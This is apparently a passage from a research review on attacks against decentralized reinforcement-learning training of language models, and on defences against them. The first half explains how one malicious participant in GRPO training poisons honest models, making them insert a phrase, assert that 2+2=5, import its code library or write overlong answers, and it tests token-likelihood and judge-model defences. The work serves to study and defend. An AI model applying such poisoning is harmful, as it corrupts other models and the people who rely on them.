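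GRPO gives an answer with reward $r$ the advantage $(r-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. It applies the same advantage to every word of the answer. Suppose an attacker supplies three of 12 answers, all correct but with an unwanted phrase added, and the nine honest answers are wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. The honest models learn the phrase along with the solution. If six of the honest answers were also correct, the advantage of each poisoned answer would fall to 0.58.

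Blagoev and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one of them malicious, on mathematics and coding problems. They averaged each result over five runs.

| What the attacker taught | Result in honest models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers within 40 training steps |
| That 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 equal 5 | About 90% success |
| Importing the attacker's code library | Just over 50% success |
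| Unnecessarily long answers | More than twice the usual length |

Attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters. An attacker has more power if each participant chooses its own prompts, because the attacker then writes every answer in the group. It can submit nonsense for half of them to make the poisoned half look better. If everyone answers the same prompts, honest answers dilute the attack, and the attack fails when the attacker's share is very small.

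These models all learn the same task, but an answer with an unusual reward isn't necessarily malicious. Early in training, most answers are wrong, and the model needs to learn from the rare correct one. Blagoev and colleagues therefore reject filters based on outlying rewards and test two other defences.

The first defence works when all participants have the same model. A receiver checks that each word fragment in an answer is among the 50 its own model considers most likely at that point. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code attack, but not the false arithmetic or the long answers. The false arithmetic apparently passed because "5" is a plausible enough continuation of "2+2=", and the attacker had generated the long answers with the trained model. If participants could reproduce computations exactly and shared their random seeds, they could regenerate each answer and reject any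 that differed.

The second defence uses a separate language model as a judge. A judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 1.5 per cent of answers with false arithmetic and 3.8 per cent of those with the phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of good honest answers. In training it stopped the phrase and the code attack, and the models unlearned the false arithmetic after about 50 steps. It couldn't stop the long answers, which were correct, so limiting their length would need a separate rule. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who write text designed to fool the judge.

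*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO is hard to poison with false human preferences, because it doesn't use them. But the paper assumes here that a central system trains the model on trusted computers. If the system accepts answers from untrusted participants, attackers can poison those answers instead.

### What a coordinator buys

A trusted coordinator sends every agent the same result, so Byzantine agents can't make honest agents disagree by sending them different messages. The coordinator also sees every update, which makes filtering easier. If it has its own copy of the task, it can test policies or learn from experience that no agent can falsify. FedPG-BR and the server version of Jordan and colleagues' method both use such experience. Ma and colleagues object that giving the server access to agents' environments weakens the agents' privacy.

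Every guarantee depends on the coordinating server. An attacker who controls the server can send any policy to every agent, and no rule for filtering the agents' updates will help. Splitting agents into groups doesn't remove this risk if the same server trains all the policies. Learning also stops if the server fails.

Some of these results carry over to agents with different rewards. A coordinator still prevents inconsistent messages, and Lin, Gade and colleagues' target of a weighted average is still meaningful. Jordan and colleagues' bound on robust aggregation also holds, but extra experience no longer shrinks it to zero. Their convergence theorem does not carry over, because it requires all honest gradients to estimate the same quantity. Fang and colleagues tested agents with different rewards, but only by adding small random noise to a common reward. Noise with mean zero hardly changes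 which policy is best, so their test is weak evidence about agents with different goals.

Voting remains hard to manipulate when goals differ, but it may choose the wrong action. Suppose three groups would each gain 1 from action A, and two would each gain 4 from action B. The vote picks A by 3 to 2, for a total gain of 3, although B would give 8. Because the vote is close, a single malicious agent could reverse it.
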